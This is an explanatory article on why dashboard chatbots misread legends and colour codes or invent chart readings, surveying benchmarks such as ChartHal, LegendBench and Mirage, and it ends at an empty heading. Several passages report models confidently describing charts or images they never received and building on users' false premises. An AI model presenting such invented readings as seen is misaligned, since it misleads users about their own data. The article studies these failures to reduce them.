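# Giving chatbots written legends, colour codes and visual cues so that they do not invent readings of dashboards

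## What a dashboard assistant receives and what it must decode

A dashboard is a screen of several charts and controls that shows the current state of some data, such as a company's sales or a student's progress through a course. Practitioners use the word loosely. *The Future of Visualization Dashboards in the Age of Generative AI* (Dhanoa, Dai and colleagues, 2026) defines a dashboard as "a collection of interactive visualizations on a single screen" that communicates findings and supports decisions. Makers of dashboard software have begun to add chatbots, such as Copilot in Microsoft's Power BI and Tableau Agent in Tableau. Users can ask these chatbots in ordinary language what a chart shows, and a large language model composes the answer. Some large language models accept only text, while multimodal models also accept images.

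Dashboard assistants sometimes misdescribe a chart or describe things that no chart on the screen shows. One remedy is to write down what each colour, symbol and axis means and give the model that record with every question. How much the record can help depends on which part of the reading went wrong and what information the model received.

### An invented course dashboard

In an invented example, a course dashboard uses pairs of bars to compare a student's weekly study hours with the class median over four weeks. Orange bars show the student's hours and blue bars show the class median. A red outline on week 3 means that the student missed a deadline.

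| | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 (red outline) | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student (orange) | 6 | 4 | 7 | 3 |
| Class median (blue) | 5 | 5 | 6 | 6 |

A legend under the chart shows which colour stands for which category. It lists orange and blue but not the red outline.

A student who asks "When did I study less than the class?" should get the answer weeks 2 and 4. A model that swaps the two colours will answer weeks 1 and 3. If the student asks how many weeks were below the class, the same model will give the correct answer, two, by accident. The model may also misread the red outline. Because red often marks a bad value, it may tell the student that red means "low hours", even though the outlined week, week 3, was the student's best.

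### How a person reads a chart

In *A Theory of Graph Comprehension*, which sets out an account of chart reading that still underlies work on the subject, the psychologist Steven Pinker writes that every graph uses the visible properties of drawn objects to convey sets of values that belong together. On the course dashboard, each bar conveys three values: the week, whose hours they are, and the number of hours. The last orange bar is the triple (4, student, 3), and the whole chart conveys eight such triples plus the fact about the deadline. A mark is a drawn element that stands for data, such as a bar, a point or a line. A visual encoding is the rule by which a chart shows data through colour, position, length, size or shape. Here horizontal position encodes the week, fill colour the person, and height the hours.

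Pinker takes the tasks of a graph reader from the French cartographer Jacques Bertin. The reader uses the labels to work out what the graph is about, then matches each visible property to a variable, and then reads each variable's level from the level of its property. For the student's question, this means finding the pair of bars for a given week, learning from the legend that orange is the student, and following the top of each bar across to the axis to get the hours. The student can compare the two numbers and draw a conclusion only after these steps.

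A colour swap exchanges the middle member of all eight triples but leaves every week and every number of hours correct. The resulting answer can sound precise because each figure in it is on the chart.

Pinker also points out that people can learn a good deal from a graph with no labels. They can see that one quantity peaked and then fell without knowing what the quantity was. They do this using what Pinker calls a graph schema, which is remembered general knowledge of how a type of chart works. The schema for bar charts directs attention to the heights of the bars and away from irrelevant features, such as the jagged outline of their tops.

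General knowledge does not settle what a colour means on a particular display, so a reader, human or machine, has to look it up. *Chatting with a Learning Analytics Dashboard* (Jin, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes two chatbots built for a hospital simulation in which red identifies one of the two primary nurses. *Augmenting a Large Language Model with a Combination of Text and Visual Data* (Mena, Kouyoumdjian and colleagues, 2025) reports on animated globes connected to a language model. Red marks the fastest winds on one globe and the coasts that a tsunami hit hardest on another.

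The lookup is harder than it seems because the legend usually sits some distance from the marks it explains. *LegendBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a set of test questions about legends, therefore separates reading the legend from matching its entries to the right marks. It then tests extracting a value and reasoning about it, and also whether the model declines to answer when the legend is missing or hidden. It defines "legend" broadly, to include names written directly beside a line and the graded colour bar of a heatmap as well as the usual box. It also distinguishes charts in which two visual properties carry the same information from charts in which they carry different information. The course dashboard is of the second kind, and it is awkward to read because both properties are colours, with the fill showing the person and the outline showing the deadline.

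### What the model may receive instead

A person looks at the screen, while a model works from whatever the software sends it, which may be a picture, some text, the instructions for drawing the chart, the numbers, or several of these together. For the course dashboard, the differences are as follows.

| Input | Meaning of the colours | Hours | Left to guesswork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image | On-screen legend, which the model must match to the bars | Estimated against the axis | What the red outline means |
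| Written description | Stated, if its author included it | Usually absent | The numbers |
| Chart specification | Colour codes tied to field names | Present only if the file contains the data | What an obscure field name means |
| Table of plotted values | Absent | Exact | Which numbers belong to "the orange bars" |

An image comes closest to what the user sees. Omni, a maker of analytics software, lets users paste images into the chat of its dashboard assistant as visual context. A screenshot contains the marks, the axis and the on-screen legend, so a multimodal model can in principle follow every step that a person follows. But each step is a visual judgement that can fail. OpenAI warns users that its model may struggle with graphs in which colours or line styles vary, as they do in most charts that need a legend. Even a model that read the image perfectly could not tell what the red outline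 means, because the screenshot does not explain it.

Text-only assistants have the opposite difficulty, which Mena and colleagues call "LLM blindness". A model may be able to explain ocean temperatures in detail but not identify the green patch on the map. A written description can supply some of the missing information. *Hey Dashboard!* (Dhanoa, Molina León and colleagues, 2025) presents Diana, an assistant that teaches people to use a Power BI dashboard. Diana's model receives the charts' titles, layout and axes, along with descriptions by the dashboard's author, but not the data values. It can therefore explain what the y-axis stands for but cannot report a figure. When a request needs information outside its context, it returns "NOT IN DATA" and directs the user to the right part of the dashboard. The designers withheld the values because they wanted people to do their own analysis. Power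 BI's programming interface does not supply the positions of legends and axes, so the software estimates them from each chart's position and type.

A chart specification is the machine-readable file from which software draws a chart. *EncQA* (2025) lists the formats that researchers have given to models in place of pictures, including data tables, SVG drawings and specifications in Vega-Lite, a widely used language for describing charts. A specification for the course dashboard would tie orange to a field called "student" and the red outline to a field called "deadline_missed", so the model would not have to match colours by eye. But the file is written for drawing software, and its field names may be unclear. If "deadline_missed" were instead called "flag_2", the model could tell that red marks a flag but would have to guess which one. Microsoft's *Summarize a report with Copilot* advises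 authors to give fields meaningful names even where the chart does not display them.

Specifications can also contain steps that are not visible in the chart. *CycleChart* (2025), a method for training models both to read charts and to produce them, removes grouping and aggregation from the specifications that a model must recover from images, because nobody can infer those operations from the image alone. The blue bars would look the same whether they showed means or medians, if the two happened to be equal.

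With a table, the model no longer has to estimate heights, but it may still have to calculate the plotted values. *CycleChart* does all the grouping and averaging first and saves the result, so its table contains exactly the values that the marks show, which for the course dashboard would be eight numbers. The source behind those numbers might hold a row for every student and every study session, and a model that received it would have to calculate the medians again. Tableau uses both kinds of data, drawing on the charts in the dashboard for its insight summaries and querying the underlying data source for its question-and-answer function. Neither kind of table normally records colours, so a model given only the table usually could not answer a student who asks "What are the orange bars?"

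Commercial assistants tend to combine inputs. GoodData's *Summarize Visualizations and Dashboards with AI Assistant* lists the chart's configuration, metric descriptions, filters, time range and computed values. Copilot selects up to 20 relevant charts and uses their data, including pop-up notes that appear only when the user points at a mark, so it can receive more than the user sees. Jin and colleagues took a different approach, in a setting closer to that of the course dashboard. Their chatbots used GPT-4o, a multimodal model, to interpret three displays of how nursing students had worked together, and searched a database of written background material for passages relevant to each question.

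Combining inputs does not tell the model how they correspond. If it receives a screenshot and a table with columns "student" and "class_median", it still has to work out that the orange bars show the "student" column, which it might do by comparing the bar heights with the numbers or by guessing.

A person at the screen also knows the dashboard state, meaning the filters, selections and time range in force when the user asks a question, but a model may not. *TwinBI* (2026), a system that logs what users do on a dashboard, gives the example "Why did this category increase?", which has no definite meaning without the active chart and its filters. If a student narrows the course dashboard to weeks 3 and 4 and asks which of the weeks shown fell below the class, the assistant should name only week 4. A correct legend and a complete table would not show that the student had changed the view.

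### Misreadings, fabricated readings and wrong inferences

The research literature uses "hallucination" for output that the input does not support. On a dashboard, the word covers two failures. A misreading is a wrong statement about something the chart shows, as when a model takes the blue bars for the student's. A fabricated reading is a statement about something the chart does not show, presented as if the model had read it there, as when a model reports the student's hours for week 5 although the chart stops at week 4. The guess that red means "low hours" is a borderline case. It counts as a misreading because the red outline is on the screen, but the model had to invent a legend entry to produce it.

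Accuracy is a poor test of whether an assistant has read a chart. A text-only assistant with no information about colour might correctly guess that orange represents the student. Tableau Agent might give a correct figure that is in the data source but in none of the charts. The data supports that answer, so it is a fabricated reading only if the assistant presents it as something a chart shows.

A wrong inference is a separate kind of error, in which the model draws an incorrect conclusion from a correct reading. For example, a model might read every bar correctly, know what the red outline means, and still tell the student that missing the deadline caused the drop to three hours in week 4. The chart shows the drop and the missed deadline, but not what caused the drop. Faulty arithmetic is also a wrong inference, as when a model reads 6, 4, 7 and 3 correctly but adds them up to 21.

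An observer often cannot tell from the final answer alone which kind of error occurred. "Weeks 1 and 3" might come from swapped colours or from a comparison made backwards. Zhang and colleagues address this by asking separate questions about each stage of the same reading. Gemini-2.5-Flash answered 54 percent of their reasoning questions correctly overall, but 80 percent of those for which it had also got the earlier stages right. Many apparent reasoning errors were therefore caused by earlier misreadings, although some of the gap may reflect easier charts, on which reading and reasoning both tend to go well. The remaining 20 percent went wrong after a successful reading, so a better legend would probably not have prevented those errors.

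Grounding means tying a model's statements to supplied information that someone can check. Copilot's summaries, for instance, cite the charts behind them. Some researchers use the word more narrowly. One of the grounding tasks in *Show Me the Answer* (2026) is to find the chart a user describes and return the coordinates of a box around it. Zhang and colleagues use "legend grounding" to mean applying the legend's mapping to the plot. Pointing to the right chart is useful evidence, but a model can do it and still mix up what the chart's colours mean.

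Visual metadata is a written record of a display's charts, legends, colour codes, axes and other cues. It is predefined if it exists before the conversation starts. Microsoft uses the term, without defining it, for what Copilot examines in a report. For the course dashboard, the record would contain at least three entries: orange bars are the student's hours, blue bars are the class median, and a red outline means a missed deadline. These entries do not give the heights of the bars. The screenshot does not explain the red outline, and a specification might record its meaning only under an obscure name.

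Mena and colleagues' system answers visitors' questions about globe displays, such as "What does the green color mean?" The displays are finished videos with no data behind them, so the system cannot be given a table of values. Instead, it keeps a structured text file for each display, which includes the display's visual cues and colour codes, and adds that file to every prompt. Models produce this predefined file. A vision model describes sampled frames of the video, and a language model then merges that description with the existing text about the dataset.

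## How often models misread charts or describe what is not there

Wang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *ChartHal*, put 1,062 questions about scientific charts to 15 multimodal models and counted the responses that contained hallucinations. GPT-5, at high reasoning effort, gave an acceptable response to only 34.46 percent of the questions. It did much better on questions that the charts could answer, and most of its failures came from questions about missing information, false premises or unrelated topics.

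### Questions with and without an answer in the chart

Wang and colleagues sorted their questions by type and by relation to the chart. The three types were descriptive (answerable straight from the chart), reasoning (requiring a calculation or inference) and open-ended (requiring an explanation or prediction). Combining these with four possible relations to the chart gives twelve scenarios. The course dashboard from the previous section can illustrate the four relations.

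| Relation to the chart | Questions | Example | Response that scores a point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 239 | How many hours did I study in week 4? | The correct answer, three |
| Inexistent | 344 | How many hours did I study in week 5? | A statement that the chart does not show week 5 |
| Contradictory | 210 | My hours peaked in week 1. How many did I study then? | A correction of the false premise, with or without the right figure |
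| Irrelevant | 269 | How high is Mount Everest? | A statement that the question is unrelated to the chart, and no answer |

The charts came from CharXiv, a collection of figures from research papers. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote the questions and reference answers, and human annotators discarded the bad ones and corrected the rest. Each model received a chart and a question, with no hint that it could decline to answer. GPT-4o then judged whether each response met the criteria for its scenario, and a model's score is the percentage of its responses that did.

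| Model | Normal | Inexistent | Contradictory | Irrelevant | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 70.71 | 29.07 | 19.52 | 20.82 | 34.46 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58.58 | 52.62 | 49.52 | 36.80 | 49.34 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 50.63 | 69.77 | 19.05 | 65.06 | 54.24 |
| o4-mini (high effort) | 65.27 | 14.53 | 3.33 | 10.78 | 22.79 |

GPT-5 was the best of these four at normal questions, but about four times in five it left a false premise unchallenged or built on it. Six of the open-weight models scored zero on contradictory questions. Such questions are likely on a dashboard, because a user who has misread the legend will repeat the mistake in their question. A student who thinks the blue bars are their own might ask, "Why have my hours never fallen?" The blue bars never fall, but the student's real hours fell twice, so an assistant that accepts the premise will explain a pattern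 that isn't in the student's data.

The overall scores depend heavily on the mix of questions. About 77 percent had no answer in the chart, which favours models that decline readily. Qwen2.5-VL-72B handled about 55 percent of these correctly and GPT-5 about 24 percent, so Qwen scored higher overall even though it failed half of the questions the chart could answer. People who use a dashboard at work probably ask mostly answerable questions. If nine in ten questions were answerable, the same accuracy on each type would give overall scores of about 66 percent for GPT-5, 57 percent for Gemini and 51 percent for Qwen, which reverses the order.

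Raising the reasoning effort, a setting that lets a model work through more steps before it replies, hardly helped. GPT-5 went from 34.37 to 34.46 percent and o4-mini from 22.41 to 22.79, while GPT-5-mini fell from 27.02 to 26.74. Wang and colleagues suggest that when a model has misread the picture, further reasoning only builds on the error. That explanation fits misreadings better than it fits the question about week 5, where the model only has to notice that the week is missing.

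They also tried three published methods for reducing hallucination on LLaVA-1.5-7B, a small and older model that scored only 4.14 percent without help:

- HA-DPO trains a model to prefer accurate responses to hallucinated ones. The score fell slightly, to 4.05.
- VCD compares the model's output for the original image with its output for a distorted copy, to remove answers that owe more to habit than to the picture. The score rose to 6.78.
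- WoodPecker uses object detectors to check and correct the response. The score rose to 11.21.

Of the three methods, only WoodPecker was also tested on a strong model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, where it lowered the overall score from 54.24 to 51.41 and the score on normal questions from 50.63 to 43.10. These results provide little evidence about whether written legends would help, because none of the three methods gives the model information from outside the image.

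### What counted as a hallucination

Some of the responses that scored zero were not hallucinations in the ordinary sense. The clearest cases are answers to irrelevant questions, because the grading instructions give a zero to any response that tries to answer one. A model that gives Everest's correct height from general knowledge fails, even if it first explains that the chart has nothing to do with mountains. When the irrelevant questions are left out, GPT-5's score rises but is still poor, at about 39 percent, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at about 54 percent, takes first place from Qwen, at about 51.

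The rule for contradictory questions is also strict. If a student says "My hours peaked in week 1. What was the class median that week?", the answer "five" is true but scores zero unless the model also points out that the peak came in week 3. Failing to correct a user is a fault, but a different one from making something up.

Open-ended normal questions have the opposite problem, because GPT-4o graded responses on whether they sounded suitably uncertain and gave plausible reasons, without checking them against the chart. GPT-4o could therefore pass a hedged response that mixed up the colours and fail a correct one that sounded confident. These questions make up 75 of the 239 normal ones, so GPT-5's 70.71 percent is only a rough measure of how often it read the charts correctly.

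GPT-4o never saw the charts. For the irrelevant questions, and for most of those about missing information, it was given only the question, the response and a statement that the chart held no answer. If that statement was wrong, GPT-4o could not detect the error, so the scores depend on the human annotators having caught such mistakes. o4-mini's overall score was among the lowest of the commercial models, although using it to write the questions might have been expected to favour it.

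For dashboards, the most important fact about the ChartHal test is that the models had no instruction about declining to answer. Wang and colleagues tested the effect of such an instruction on the small set of unanswerable questions in CharXiv. Qwen2.5-VL-3B scored 76.0 percent when told what to reply if a question has no answer, and 1.4 percent when not told. The larger Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 56.6 percent with the instruction and 18.0 percent without it. Since the smaller model did better with the instruction, it may have declined more freely without being better at telling which questions had answers. Wang and colleagues left the instruction out of ChartHal to see what models do unprompted. Makers of dashboard assistants often include one, as the designers of Diana did with its "NOT IN DATA" reply, so the ChartHal scores should not be read as error rates for finished products.

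### Results on dashboards, and on newer models

*ChartQAPro* (Masry, Islam and colleagues, 2025) tested models on material closer to everyday use. It has 1,948 questions about 1,341 charts, including 258 dashboards, from 157 online sources. People wrote the unanswerable questions to stay close to the chart's topic. According to Wang and colleagues, 368 questions were unanswerable, and the prompts told the models how to respond to them.

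Even with that instruction, the models often answered anyway. Gemini 2.0 Flash handled 63 percent of the unanswerable questions correctly, GPT-4o 50 percent and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 48 percent. Three models built specifically for charts scored between 0 and 0.27 percent. Reading a chart well and knowing when to decline were again partly separate abilities. Claude was the best of the commercial models on answerable questions, at 58 percent. GPT-4o scored only 40 percent on those but was slightly better than Claude at declining.

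The commercial models did no worse on dashboards than on single charts. Claude scored 57 percent on dashboards and 55 percent on single charts, and GPT-4o scored 44 and 40 percent. This does not show that dashboards are easier, because the two groups had different questions. The dashboards were also static screenshots with no filters. When Masry and colleagues examined errors in 150 sampled cases, they found that the commercial models mainly had trouble reading values, especially from crowded charts and charts without printed numbers. These errors are misreadings on questions that the chart can answer. People who took the same test scored 85 percent overall, while the best model scored 56 percent.

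All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and developers have since replaced most of them. Research from 2026 tests newer models, but with different methods. In *Chartographer*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2026) rebuilt existing charts as code, changed the data and asked the same questions again. Models that had answered correctly about the original chart often failed on the altered one, which suggests that some of their earlier success came from shortcuts or familiarity. A live dashboard changes in much the same way each time it refreshes, because the layout stays the same while the numbers change. *ChartArena* (2026), a test of converting charts into structured data, includes an example in which Gemini 3.1 Pro misread a character on a hand-drawn pie chart as a more plausible one. One example cannot establish how often this happens, but it shows that a recent model can replace what is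 on the page with a more plausible reading.

Newer models do not always hallucinate less. Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models*, found that GPT-5.2 hallucinated more than GPT-5.0 and GPT-5.1 on a broad collection of images, but they did not report separate results for charts. None of these three studies measures how often a current model accepts a false premise about a chart, so the rate for today's assistants could be higher or lower than the 2025 figures.

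### Descriptions of charts that the model never saw

In the tests so far, the model received the chart. An assistant can also describe a chart it has not received, or one that is not on the screen.

*Vibe Visualizing* (Lee, Ward and colleagues, 2026), a study of how beginners make charts with chatbots, found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 sometimes described patterns in charts that were missing or empty. Twenty people with no training in visualisation completed 60 sessions with ChatGPT, and the researchers then sent the opening prompts from those sessions to Gemini and Claude. Claude usually replied with an interactive dashboard it had made, but some of these failed to appear or appeared without data. In several cases, which the researchers did not count, Claude interpreted the chart anyway. Beside an empty chart about cars, it wrote, "The strong downward slope you see is the negative correlation".

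Claude had the car data, and more powerful engines do tend to use more fuel, so its conclusion was probably right. It still fabricated a reading, because it directed the user to a slope that was not on the screen. A dashboard assistant that works from the underlying data could make the same mistake if a chart fails to load, since the data does not include what the user's screen shows. Here, only the researchers saw the empty chart. The beginners might not have checked such a claim, as Lee and colleagues found only three attempts to verify data in the 60 ChatGPT sessions.

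For *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 questions about images and sent them to models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, with no image attached. On average, the models described the missing image with no sign of doubt more than 60 percent of the time. Gemini 3 Pro reported a Texas number plate in one case and exactly 98 people in a crowd in another. The paper calls these descriptions mirages. Its published examples range from X-rays to paintings but include no charts.

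In the same study, adding an instruction to base statements on "the visual evidence in the data" made models more likely to describe missing images, and most then did so 90 to 100 percent of the time. The instruction implies that an image is present. The models were more likely to notice a missing image in ordinary chat interfaces than when software called them directly, but a line stating that there was one attachment removed most of that advantage. If a dashboard's prompt always says that a screenshot is attached, the model could likewise describe an image it never received when the capture fails.

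In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026) tested models on infographics, which are closer to charts. They took 500 questions about infographics, removed the images, and sent the questions to five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. On average, the models answered 61 percent of the questions, responded that the image was missing for 23 percent, and returned nothing for 16 percent. The empty responses should not count as declining, because across all the subjects tested they came mostly from GPT-5.5, which also returned many of them when it had the image. Of the responses that contained text, nearly three quarters were answers.

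About a third of the scored responses were correct when the model did not have the image, compared with 88 percent when it did. Infographics often present public facts that may have been in the model's training data. A student's study hours are not public, so an assistant guessing them would probably be right less often.

The models declined more often when the question made it obvious that the answer was printed on a particular page. For questions about scanned documents, they declined 43 percent of the time and answered 39 percent of the time. Models may therefore be less likely to invent an answer to "What is the figure in the top right corner?" than to "Did sales rise?", which is easier to answer with a plausible guess.

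An outdated image is harder to notice than a missing one. In a separate test, Ahmed and colleagues showed ten open-weight models, with 7 to 12 billion parameters, a blank image or one that did not belong to the question. The models responded as though the image supported the question in 45 to 88 percent of cases, depending on the model. These figures are probably somewhat high, because the automatic judge counted more such responses than human annotators did in a sample that both rated. Ahmed and colleagues mention stale screenshots as a practical danger. On the course dashboard, a screenshot taken before the student changed the filter would look normal, so the model could not tell from the image that it was out of date.

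Models can also answer many chart questions correctly without the chart, using general knowledge of charts. *Charts Are Beyond Pixels* (2026) reports a test of seven models on 727 multiple-choice questions about charts. Removing the images lowered the models' average accuracy by 10 to 26 percentage points, but they still scored 78 to 92 percent on questions about the function of a chart's parts. One model did better at judging the visibility order of a chart's layers without the image (68 percent) than with it (56 percent). Because the models were told that the images were missing and had to choose an option, their answers were requested guesses, not fabricated readings.

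A text-only assistant is always in this position when a user refers to something on the screen. None of these experiments tested such an assistant on a dashboard, but Asadi and colleagues showed that a model can sound as if it has seen an image when it has not. They trained a small text-only model on 100,000 questions about chest X-rays with the images removed. On new questions, it outperformed the leading multimodal models and, by more than 10 percent on average, human radiologists. Its explanations referred to visible features, as a radiologist's would. It had learned patterns in how people wrote the questions and answers, and those patterns would not carry over to a company's dashboard.

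An ordinary text-only assistant has had no such training, but it often has more information to guess from. If it receives the table of study hours and the student asks about the red outline, it can guess "low hours". The withheld-image tests suggest that many models would give that guess without mentioning that they cannot see the outline.

### Why models answer instead of declining

Wang and colleagues trace the fabricated answers in their test to a bias towards answering, and cite *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), which compares a language model to a student sitting an exam. Most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being correct earns p points on average, while declining earns none, so guessing never scores worse. Developers who select and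 train models to do well on such tests therefore end up with models that guess.

Penalising wrong answers would change the incentive to guess. Suppose a right answer gains one point, a wrong answer loses three, and declining scores zero. A guess with probability p of being right then scores p − 3(1 − p) on average. This is positive only if p is above 75 percent, so a model that is less sure than that scores higher by declining. Kalai and colleagues propose that tests state such a penalty openly, so that a model can work out how confident it must be to answer.

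Zhou and colleagues also blame a later stage of training, in which developers reward responses that people find helpful. A model can learn from this that it will be rewarded more for a full, obliging answer than for admitting it does not know. Their evidence comes mainly from comparing released models, which differ in many other ways, so it cannot isolate the effect of that reward.

Ahmed and colleagues look at what happens when developers train a model on images. Each training example consists of an image V, a question Q and the correct answer A, and the model pays a penalty, called the loss, for giving the correct answer a low probability. A model that ignores the image can still do well if the question gives the answer away. The most it can lose by not looking is

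I(A; V | Q) = H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V).

Here H(A | Q) is the uncertainty about the answer given only the question, and H(A | Q, V) is the uncertainty given both the question and the image. The difference is the information the image adds.

A model gains less from learning to read charts when the answers are easier to predict. Suppose a training set contains many clear sales charts with the question "Did sales rise?", and the answer is yes for 90 percent of them. A model that ignores the charts and always gives "yes" a probability of 90 percent has an average loss of 0.47 bits per question, compared with zero for a model that reads every chart perfectly. If the answer is yes for 99 percent of the charts, a model that ignores them and always gives "yes" a probability of 99 percent has an average loss of only 0.08 bits.

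This explains why a model might neglect an image it has. Ordinary training examples also always come with the right image, so the loss doesn't determine what the model should do when the image is absent or wrong. Ahmed and colleagues propose that the model responds as if it had the kind of image that usually accompanies such a question. For "Did sales rise?", that would be a chart of rising sales. They add that images tend to enter training sets because they show something noteworthy, which could explain why the medical images Gemini 3 Pro invented in Asadi and colleagues' study leaned towards serious disease. By the same reasoning, an assistant might invent a dramatic rise or fall on a dashboard, though neither group tested this.

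An experiment by Ahmed and colleagues supports part of the account. When given a blank or wrong image, Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered as though the image supported the question in 45 percent of cases. Further training on ordinary examples alone raised the rate to 96 percent. When they added blank images to the training data, with a refusal as the correct response, the model stopped answering about blank images but still answered 92 percent of the time when it saw a wrong image of the right general kind. It had learned to recognise blank images but had not learned to check whether an image could support the answer.

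Some of the rise to 96 percent may have come from the model learning to give short answers. The answers in the ordinary training examples were mostly very short, which leaves little room to mention that a picture is missing. Instructing the original model to answer directly, with no further training, raised its rate from 45 to 90 percent. Dashboard designers who ask for brief answers may therefore get more fabricated readings, unless they also tell the assistant what to say when it cannot see the chart.

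## Why models confuse the colours in a legend

A model can mistake one person's bars for another's even when the screenshot is clear and includes the legend. *Multimodal Information Fusion for Chart Understanding* (2026), a survey on how models read charts, calls this error "legend-series confusion". The model reads the legend's labels correctly but matches a colour to the wrong series (a set of marks that share a legend entry). On the course dashboard, such a model would report that the chart compares a student with the class, but swap the two.

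### How a model connects a colour to a category

Suppose a student asks, "What was the class median in week 4?" To get the correct answer, six hours, a reader has to match the label "class median" to its blue swatch, match the swatch to the blue bar above week 4, and remember that blue means the class until they answer. A reader who forgot the colour's meaning just before answering would say three hours, the student's own figure.

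A multimodal model has to make the same connections between lists of numbers. *Probing the Visualization Literacy of Vision Language Models* (Dong and Crisan, 2025) describes the most common design. Software cuts the image into small squares, called patches, and a vision encoder turns each patch into a list of numbers. An adapter converts these lists into the form the language model uses for words, and the software places them alongside the words of the question. The language model then combines information from different patches and words using attention, a system of weights that it computes for each input.

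On the course dashboard, the label, the swatch and the bar would probably fall in different patches. No line joins them, so the model has to match the label to the swatch beside it, and the swatch to the bar of the same colour.

Zhang and colleagues measured these stages separately in their test of legends. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for each of four of the twelve models they tested.

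| Model | Reading the legend | Matching it to marks | Extracting a value | Reasoning | Every stage correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 91.1 | 84.4 | 78.3 | 74.2 | 52.4 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 86.2 | 69.0 | 62.3 | 56.8 | 29.2 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 79.8 | 75.2 | 47.6 | 53.7 | 31.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.5 | 52.9 | 43.6 | 47.1 | 14.2 |

For the last column, the researchers grouped questions that trace one reading from the legend to the final answer, and counted a group only if the model got every question right. GPT-5.6-sol, the best model tested, passed 52 percent of the groups. Its failures look like separate small errors adding up. Multiplying its scores for reading, matching and reasoning gives 57 percent, and including value extraction gives 45 percent. With a mix of shorter and longer groups, unrelated errors would produce a pass rate of about 52 percent. The model answered each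 question separately, so it could still get the final answer right in a group it failed.

The models lost accuracy at different points. The two Qwen models dropped most sharply between reading the legend and matching it to the marks, while Gemini matched fairly well but had trouble with values. Four models built for charts scored only 15 to 17 percent on reading the legend, so they failed before they reached the bars.

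### Finding the row and naming its colour

Some models are unreliable at saying where the legend is. *ChartAB* (Bansal, Soselia and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o and several smaller open-weight models on this. Phi-3.5 leaned strongly towards "upper left" wherever the legend was, and three others leaned towards "upper right". GPT-4o had the least bias. This is only indirect evidence that models have trouble looking up colours in the legend, because a model might read a legend correctly and still describe its position wrongly.

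The same researchers asked the models which colours a chart used and measured how far each reply was from the truth. Computers store a colour as amounts of red, green and blue, each from 0 to 255, and the distance between two colours is

d = √((R₁ − R₂)² + (G₁ − G₂)² + (B₁ − B₂)²).

The median error was above 50 for every model. The two oranges (255, 165, 0) and (255, 115, 0) are 50 apart, while the first is almost 400 from pure blue. Errors of around 50 could therefore make a model confuse two shades of orange, but they would not explain why it mistakes an orange bar for a blue one. Such errors matter more on a dashboard with eight similar colours than on one with two very different ones.

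Models also confuse neighbouring shades on maps. Duan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do MLLMs See What We See?*, sorted 309 wrong answers from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 and Qwen3-VL by the reasons the models gave. On a map shaded by percentage, a model could find the right region but pick the neighbouring legend entry, 4 to 6 percent instead of 6 to 8.

*EncQA* uses simple, synthetic charts to compare different ways of showing a number. A model had to report the value of one mark to within 5 percent. The scores below are percentages of correct answers.

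| How the chart showed the value | Legend needed | GPT-4o | o1 | InternVL2-26B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | No | 54 | 48 | 48 |
| Length | No | 38 | 34 | 72 |
| Area | Yes | 20 | 14 | 10 |
| Lightness of colour | Yes | 16 | 16 | 0 |

The scores for area and lightness are worse than they look. The test's values came from a normal distribution with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 5, so a model that answered "50" every time would have been right about 38 percent of the time.

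GPT-4o and o1 could distinguish the shades, as both scored 100 percent when asked to pick the darkest or lightest circle. They failed when they had to use the legend to turn a shade into a number. The legend may not be the only cause, because a shade is harder to judge precisely than a position on an axis. Extra reasoning did not help, since o1, which works through many more steps before answering, scored no higher than GPT-4o on lightness.

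These results apply to graded colours, such as those on a heatmap. *EncQA* has no equivalent test for colours that stand for categories, because its questions about them involve counting marks, as in "How many blue circles are in the chart?" GPT-4o answered 96 percent of the simplest of these questions correctly, but it did not need to know what blue meant.

### Matching the swatch to the bar

Zhang and colleagues tested whether correct answers depended on the legend by altering the legends and asking again. When they changed which colour belonged to which label, GPT-5.6-sol gave the new correct answer 80 percent of the time. GPT-4.1-mini did so only 31 percent of the time, although it stayed correct 61 percent of the time when they changed only the legend's appearance, for example by moving or shrinking it. Some of GPT-4.1-mini's correct answers on the original charts probably did not depend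 on the legend.

One shortcut is to infer a series' rank on the chart from its position in the legend. Designers often list series in the order they appear on the chart, with the top line first. Zhang and colleagues asked Qwen3.5-27B for the rank of a series and rotated the legend so that its order matched the chart only some of the time. Accuracy was 58 percent when the two orders matched. When they conflicted, 30 percent of the answers were correct and 36 percent gave the series' position in the legend. On the course dashboard, where the legend lists the student first, a model with this habit might say that the student's bar is taller in week 4.

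A model can also correctly identify the order of the colours in a legend but fail to apply it to the plotted marks, as in one example from *From Charts to Code* (2025), a test in which models write the code to redraw a chart.

Replacing colours with patterns would probably make the confusion worse. When Zhang and colleagues varied how they marked the series in bar, pie and area charts, Qwen3.5-27B matched the legend to the marks 80 percent of the time with colours and 50 percent with textures such as hatching or dots. With both, it scored 72 percent, so adding a texture to help people who cannot distinguish the colours might lower this model's accuracy. In scatter plots, however, giving each series its own shape as well as its own colour raised the score from 83 to 92 percent.

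Further training improves matching, but the gains are limited. When the researchers trained Qwen3-8B on examples of what it did worst, its matching score rose from 53 to 69 percent. The same amount of training on randomly chosen examples raised it to about 62 percent.

Charts with many coloured segments are hard for models in general. In Duan and colleagues' test, Qwen3-VL had perfect scores on several chart types but got 67 percent on pie charts and 52 percent on stacked bars. Claude Sonnet 4 got 47 and 72 percent respectively. The researchers partly blame the colours, but pie slices and stacked segments are also harder to measure than bars that start from a common baseline, and Claude's most common problem on these charts was misreading values. The test had only 53 questions across 12 chart types, so each type's score is based on very few questions.

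### Keeping the colour and the category together

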